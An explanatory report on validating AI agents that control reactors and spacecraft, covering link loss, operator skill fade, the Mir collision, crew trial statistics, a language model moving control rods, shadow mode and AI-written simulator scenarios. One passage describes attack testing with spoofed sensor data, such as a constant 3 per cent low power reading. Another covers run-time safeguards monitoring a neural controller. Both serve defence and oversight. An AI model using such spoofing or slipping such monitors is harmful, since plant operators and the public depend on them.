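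PUR-1 is a low-risk reactor for such a test. According to POWER Magazine's *Fully Digital Nuclear I&C Upgrade Gets 'Unprecedented' NRC License*, it was designed for 12 kilowatts and ran at 1 kilowatt. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (2026) describes a core with three control rods, cooled by natural circulation without pumps. At 1 kilowatt, decay heat just after a shutdown is at most about 70 watts, compared with some 200 megawatts in a large power reactor. The test shows that a learning system can remotely make small corrections to a running reactor, but it provides no evidence about accidents, large power changes, or cooling after a shutdown.

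Chatzidakis (2026), the reactor's associate director, describes a related project in which software makes more of the decision. One program identifies whether the reactor is starting up, shutting down or running steadily, and others look for abnormal readings. Fixed rules limit which actions the software may consider. A forecasting model predicts the result of each allowed action, and a scoring system rules out any that is predicted to break a safety limit and picks the best of the rest. A wrong forecast could make an unsafe action look acceptable, just as wrong information could with the filters used in run-time assurance.

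A remote link also gives attackers a way in. The Purdue team has tested detection programs on false data, including a small constant error added to a sensor's readings. A remote controller that received a power reading 3 per cent too low would raise the true power to compensate. Chatzidakis notes that a shortage of abnormal data can limit how well such programs learn to recognise an attack.

Good records also help. PUR-1 archives all instrument readings, operator actions, alarms and rod positions, along with network and computer data (Chatzidakis, 2023), so investigators can check whether a strange reading came from the reactor, the network link or an intruder.

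### When the connection fails

A remotely operated reactor must be able to reach a safe state without its link to the remote controller. Local equipment can monitor a regular signal from that controller and take over if several signals are missing. In an illustrative system, a signal might arrive every tenth of a second. After one second without one, the local controller would ignore the remote controller and leave the rods where they are. If the link did not return within a set time, the local controller would lower the power and eventually shut the reactor down.

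The protection system must never depend on the communication link to the remote operators. Cooling must also continue without the link, either passively or with local equipment and staff. The remote operators' screens should show the age of every reading, because a frozen display of a healthy reactor looks just like a live one. When the link returns, remote control should resume only after the operators have checked their understanding of the plant against its actual state.

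A spacecraft often has to carry on with its task when it loses contact with Earth. Apollo crews entered lunar orbit by firing their engine behind the Moon, where they could not communicate with Earth. Controllers checked the spacecraft's condition and approved the burn before it went behind the Moon. If the software had stopped the burn because contact was lost, the spacecraft would have missed its planned orbit.

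An uncrewed probe typically has a timer that restarts with each command from Earth. If the timer runs out, the software switches to the spare receiver or another antenna in case the radio has failed. A crew can do much more, but only with procedures, telemetry and spare parts on board. The crew also needs to know in advance when full authority passes to it. Near Mars, one such period is predictable, because the Sun disturbs radio signals for about two weeks whenever it comes between Mars and Earth.

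A reactor in space must meet both sets of demands. The Vanguard USA's *SpaceNukes wins DARPA Fat Cat deal for Kilopower test* reports that DARPA, the US military's research agency, has hired SpaceNukes and Los Alamos National Laboratory to build and test a small reactor with active control rods. DARPA wants fully autonomous control because rapid changes in such reactors are "too complex for human operators to manage independently". A space reactor that shut down whenever its link failed could cut off power to the crew's air supply or the ship's engines.

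## Training crews and testing them together with the agent

A crew that loses its agent or its link to Earth has to rely on skills it may not have used for months, so training has to keep those skills usable. The crew and the agent also have to be tested together, because their joint performance can't be predicted from either one's record alone.

### How skills fade

In 1998, Winfred Arthur and colleagues pooled earlier studies of skill loss. People lost almost nothing in the first day without practice, but after more than a year their performance had dropped by about 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person then does worse than 92 per cent of people did at the end of training. Skill at mental tasks faded more than skill at physical ones. Professionals with years of practice probably forget more slowly than people who have just learned a task.

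Stephen Casner and colleagues found a similar difference among professionals in 2014, when they tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still fly by hand and scan their instruments fairly well, though they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step and recognising a failed instrument. A control room operator might likewise remember how to close a valve but have trouble working out which valve to close.

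In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI image-recognition software, not a language model, to find growths in the bowel. When the doctors later worked without it, they found a precancerous growth in 22.4 per cent of examinations, compared with 28.4 per cent before the software was introduced. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain some of the drop.

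An agent can take away most of a crew's diagnostic practice without anyone planning it. Suppose, for illustration, that a plant has 24 minor faults a year and six crews, so each crew diagnoses about four a year. If the agent diagnoses 23 of the 24, each crew diagnoses only one about every six years.

US rules require operators to work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep their licences active. Operators must also pass regular tests and practise listed tasks, such as controlling feedwater by hand during start-up. An operator could meet the shift requirement while an agent did all the diagnosis, so a plant with an agent should also record how often each operator diagnoses a fault unaided.

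Crews need to practise the whole task with the agent switched off, from noticing the first odd reading to checking that the repair worked. Short sessions spread over the year preserve a skill better than one long session. When there is time, crews can also practise on real faults by writing down their own diagnosis before the agent shows its answer. Some simulator sessions should include wrong advice from the agent, since AutoCAMS participants who had seen the aid make an early mistake rarely followed its later mistakes.

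### The collision at Mir

On 25 June 1997, an uncrewed Progress supply ship hit the Russian space station Mir while the station's commander, Vasily Tsibliyev, was steering the ship by remote control. Progress ships normally docked using Kurs, an automatic system that measured their distance and closing speed by radio. Kurs was expensive and came from Ukraine, and Russia wanted to know whether crews could dock the ships without it.

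The manual system, TORU, sent pictures from a camera on the Progress to a screen inside Mir, where Tsibliyev steered with two hand controllers. In a first test in March, the picture failed and the ship flew past the station. Controllers suspected interference from the Kurs radar, so they kept the radar off in June, which also removed the measurements of distance and speed. Tsibliyev had to judge both from the size of the station on his screen. His crewmates, Aleksandr Lazutkin and Michael Foale, looked for the ship through the windows but did not see it until it was close.

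Size is a poor guide to speed at long range. For a station of a given width, the apparent size and its rate of growth are roughly:

angle = width ÷ distance

growth of angle = width × speed ÷ distance²

Suppose a ship is approaching a station 30 metres wide at 3 metres a second (illustrative figures). From 1,000 metres away, the station looks 1.7 degrees wide and grows by 0.005 degrees a second. From 100 metres it grows a hundred times faster, but the ship is 33 seconds from hitting it. If the ship can slow by 0.05 metres per second every second, it needs 90 metres to stop, so a pilot who first notices the speed at 100 metres has about three seconds to start braking.

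The Progress struck a solar panel and the Spektr module, which began to leak air. The crew disconnected the cables running through Spektr's hatch and sealed off the module. This saved the station but cut off much of its power.

Tsibliyev had arrived on Mir in February, so he had last trained on the ground more than four months earlier. The failed test in March had given him little practice at completing a docking. More recent training would probably have helped, but only if it had included flying without range data. Crews on the International Space Station now rehearse manual docking on an onboard simulator before a Progress arrives.

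A crew can lose the same kind of information when an agent fails, if only the agent's display shows certain readings together. Practice without the agent should therefore remove its displays as well as its advice.

### How a control room is validated

*Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012), known as NUREG-0711, sets out how NRC staff review the way a plant's design accounts for its operators. One of its main tests is integrated system validation, which John O'Hara (2021) of Brookhaven National Laboratory describes as performance-based testing of whether hardware, software and personnel together meet their requirements and support safe operation.

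The test crews should represent the people who will run the plant, so a plant should not send only its best crew. The crews need a realistic range of experience, and some should be the smallest size permitted. Operators who helped design the control room should not take part, because they know how the designers expected people to use it.

The crews work in a full simulator, where every display and control responds as it would in the plant. If a scenario depends on someone opening a valve elsewhere, the testers must represent that work and the time it takes. The scenarios cover routine operation, equipment faults, failed displays and accidents, and some involve a heavy workload.

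Before the first run, the testers decide what counts as a pass. For a ruptured steam generator tube, crews might have to isolate the damaged generator within 20 minutes and never isolate a healthy one (the time is illustrative). Other measures, such as workload and situation awareness, help explain a result. A crew that isolates only the damaged generator in 19 minutes passes even if it misses two alarms, but the testers should find out why it missed them.

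Suppose five of six crews pass and the sixth isolates the wrong generator because two labels look alike. The designers change the labels, and the testers repeat the scenario with crews who have not seen it. Repeating the test makes a pass weaker evidence, however. If each crew has a 20 per cent chance of failing, all six will pass about 26 per cent of the time. With three attempts, the chance that at least one group of six passes rises to about 60 per cent, even if the corrections achieve nothing. A design that passes on its third attempt therefore needs more trials than one that passes on its first.

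Idaho National Laboratory (INL) explains how engineers can apply these checks throughout the design process instead of leaving them to the final validation. A poor label costs much less to fix on a mock-up than in a finished control room. Bye adds that designers should decide the operators' role at the start. He argues that the requirements for validating the whole system should stay the same whether or not it contains AI.

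### Scenarios to add for an agent

The requirements may stay the same, but an agent brings new ways to fail. Testers could add these to the scenarios:

| Failure | How to stage it | What the crew has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong but plausible advice | The agent names generator A and cites three correct readings, but a fourth points to generator B | Find the fourth reading before isolating either generator |
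| Silence | A feedwater leak grows and the agent gives no alert | Notice the valve position and begin a diagnosis |
| Late handover | The agent gives its first alert 20 minutes before the reactor trips | Reduce power or start auxiliary feedwater in time |
| Changed model version | The crew trains with one version and takes the test with the next | Catch the new version's errors |
| Loss in mid-task | The agent stops after closing two of five valves | Find out which valves have moved and finish by hand |

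A new model version can be harder for a crew to work with even if it is no less accurate. Suppose the old and new versions each diagnose 94 per cent of 500 recorded faults correctly (illustrative figures). Each gets 30 wrong, but if their errors are unrelated, only about two of those faults are the same. The new version therefore gets about 28 faults wrong that the old one got right. Operators who have learned which faults the old version diagnoses reliably will trust the new one on some that it gets wrong. The plant should compare the two versions fault by fault and keep the validated one until crews have practised with its replacement.

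Testers also have to decide how often the agent should be wrong. If it gives bad advice in half the runs, crews will soon check everything, which they may not do with a real agent that is nearly always right. If it is wrong in one run in 20, crews behave more naturally, but testers need 600 runs to see 30 responses to bad advice.

### How many trials are enough

Even a perfect test record leaves some doubt about the true failure rate. If each trial fails with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p for which that chance is 5 per cent:

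(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

| Trials with no failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Simulator time at two hours a trial |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 1 in 10 | 60 hours |
| 3,000 | about 1 in 1,000 | 6,000 hours |
| 3,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000,000 | 6 million hours |

Thirty perfect trials can rule out a very poor system, but they cannot distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 20 from 1 in 20,000. One failure in 30 raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 15 per cent. A simulator that runs eight hours a day for 250 days a year would need three years for 3,000 trials and 3,000 years for three million. Crew trials alone therefore cannot show that a system meets the target of one failure in a million that Bye mentions.

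The bound is also too optimistic if the trials are related. Five crews who each run six scenarios produce 30 trials, but a crew with a bad habit may repeat it in all six. Statisticians estimate the number of independent trials this is worth with:

effective n = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If each crew runs six trials (m = 6) and the correlation between results from the same crew is 0.4 (ρ = 0.4, an illustrative value), the 30 trials give only as much information as 10 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from about 10 to about 26 per cent.

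Automated runs are far cheaper. A computer can put an agent through 3,000 simulated faults overnight, but this tests only part of the joint system:

P(wrong action) = P(agent wrong) × P(crew follows it) + P(agent right) × P(crew errs anyway)

Suppose automated runs show that the agent is wrong in at most 1 in 1,000 faults, and crew trials with staged errors show that crews follow bad advice at most 1 time in 10. Crews would then act on bad advice in at most 1 in 10,000 faults. But if they also reject or mishandle good advice 1 time in 100, they would take a wrong action in about 1 in 100 faults, nearly always when the agent is right. The automated runs can't detect this problem because no crew takes part in them.

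A simulated operator can replace a real one in these trials only if its designers already know how real operators respond to the agent, which is what the trials are meant to find out. The simulation will not reproduce operators losing interest after months of use or coming to trust the agent because a colleague does. Automated runs are more useful for finding errors the agent actually makes. Testers can then show crews these errors instead of invented ones, which may be easier to spot.

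### A language model at a simulated reactor's controls

In *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, with 360 million parameters, on up to 100,000 simulated power changes in a pressurised water reactor. They tested it in thousands of runs without people. In each test, the model received a target power and produced six numbers: the position, starting time and speed for each of two groups of control rods, called banks. A physics simulator carried out the command and calculated the final power.

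More training data helped with this task. Versions trained on 1,000 and 10,000 examples came within 5 per cent of the target in 36.9 and 83.9 per cent of runs, respectively. The best version ended within 5 per cent in 97.4 per cent of 2,000 runs, and always within 10 per cent.

The model met the 5 per cent limit in every run with a power change of 10 per cent or more, but in only 86 per cent of runs with smaller changes. The averages don't show this difference. The limit is also generous for small changes, since a controller that does nothing should pass if the target is 97 per cent of the starting power. Nearly all of the misses came when the model moved both banks at once. It did this in 75 runs and met the limit in 23 of them.

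The model also gave only one command per run, so it could not use the reactor's response to correct a mistake. Lee and colleagues call the test "closed-loop" because the simulator carried out each command, but engineers normally use that term for continuous correction. The two simple controllers used for comparison had the same limitation. The better one succeeded in 75.8 per cent of runs, and Lee and colleagues accept that neither represents the best conventional control.

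Every run in the main test began at the same power with the rods in the same positions. None of the 2,000 runs had an error above 10 per cent, which puts the upper bound on the rate of such errors at about 0.15 per cent, but only for power changes like those in the test and from that starting point. Lee and colleagues then trained another version to handle two starting positions. When the positions of the two banks were swapped, 1.8 per cent of its runs had errors above 10 per cent, and the largest error was 21 per cent. This result does not contradict the bound for the first version, but it shows how much a failure rate can depend on the test conditions.

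The study did not cover sensor faults, damaged equipment, sequences of commands or work with operators. The model also outputs no confidence estimate. Lee and colleagues write that their results do not show that the system is safe to deploy. They suggest that for now the system could propose rod movements for people to test in a simulator before approving them.

### Shadow mode

Engineers can also run an agent in shadow mode on a real plant or spacecraft. The agent receives live readings and makes decisions, which software records but does not carry out. Engineers then compare these decisions with what people or conventional software did.

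AstroForge, a Californian asteroid-mining company, plans to test an AI system called Solo on its DeepSpace-2 spacecraft. Solo will make decisions during the flight, but the spacecraft will not act on them. AstroForge intends to give Solo full control of a later mission, Autonomy-1, in 2027. These plans come from the company's own account, quoted by Wall (2026) in *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*. According to Clubic's *Un vaisseau spatial piloté par une IA*, Solo monitors nearly 2,500 sensors and works on top of conventional flight software.

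No launch of DeepSpace-2 had been reported by 7 October 2026, so there are no results yet. AstroForge's *DeepSpace-2* dates the launch to the fourth quarter of 2026. Aerospace America reports that the craft will travel aboard Intuitive Machines' IM-3 lunar lander, then take three to nine months to reach an asteroid. If it launches in December, it could arrive as late as September 2027. Autonomy-1 might therefore launch before Solo completes the most demanding part of its trial.

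Shadow mode measures false alarms well because normal operation supplies plenty of data. If Solo checked each of 2,500 sensors once a minute, it would make 3.6 million checks a day. Even a false-alarm rate of one in a million checks would produce three or four false alarms a day, which engineers would notice within a week. The checking and alarm rates here are illustrative.

Shadow running is much worse at measuring missed faults, because real faults are rare. An agent that catches all 20 faults in a year of shadow running could still miss up to about 14 per cent of such faults. Engineers also cannot see where the agent's decisions would have led. If the agent chooses to switch to a spare pump but the operator repairs the first one, every later reading comes from a plant with a repaired pump. When the agent's choice differs from the operator's, engineers have to work out which choice was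 right, usually with a simulator.

Shadow mode also reveals little about teamwork, because operators who cannot see the agent's decisions cannot become complacent about them or take over too late. Once operators can see the decisions, the agent becomes an adviser and may influence what they do. A cautious plant could start with hidden decisions, then test the agent as an adviser in a simulator, and only later show its advice in the control room.

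Engineers can test safeguards in the same way. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) reports an orbital test in which a neural network controlled a satellite while two kinds of safeguard ran in shadow mode. One detects when the network is approaching a situation that nobody has verified, and the other is a run-time assurance filter. The test showed how the safeguards would have responded to the network's commands, but since they could not control the satellite, it did not show whether they could have brought it back from a dangerous state.

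### Training scenarios written by software

Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* reported on 6 October 2026 that Nuclearn will work with GSE Solutions, which makes nuclear plant simulators, to add AI to the simulators in which crews train. Instructors will be able to describe a scenario in ordinary language and have the software build it. The software will also summarise a crew's performance, adapt quizzes to each trainee and explain the plant's physics during a session. The announcement gives no evidence on whether crews learn better this way.

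Writing scenarios faster could give crews more variety. Instructors have limited time, and crews can come to recognise the same few accidents. But a simulator can produce only the faults its developers have modelled, and a language model may keep choosing familiar combinations. If a simulator modelled 200 faults, there would be 19,900 possible pairs, and a crew that practised 100 pairs a year would need 199 years to cover them. The choice of scenarios therefore matters more than how many a crew practises.

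Operators at Three Mile Island had trained on a simulator that could not reproduce the conditions they later faced. According to the President's Commission, their simulator training had also not prepared them for accidents with several failures. Scenario-writing software would not have helped, because the simulator could not show the water level rising while the system emptied.

One partial remedy is post-event testing, which, according to ANS, was introduced in the 2009 edition of ANS-3.5, the American standard for training simulators. Engineers check whether the simulator reproduces what happened in a real event at the plant. They can then correct the simulator, but only after an unexpected event has already occurred.

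The partnership creates a further risk because Nuclearn also plans to use simulator data to build decision support for operators. If the same software generates both the training scenarios and the advice to the crew, both may omit the same faults, and the crew would then be least prepared for the faults that the software does not recognise. A final test drawn from the same software would not reveal this problem.

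Plants can reduce this risk by having people outside the software team write some of the scenarios, using event reports from other plants and faults that maintenance staff have seen. They should reserve some of these scenarios for tests and keep them out of both the crews' training and the software's training data. In at least a few scenarios, no procedure should match the fault and the agent should not give the correct diagnosis, so that crews practise diagnosing faults they haven't been prepared for.
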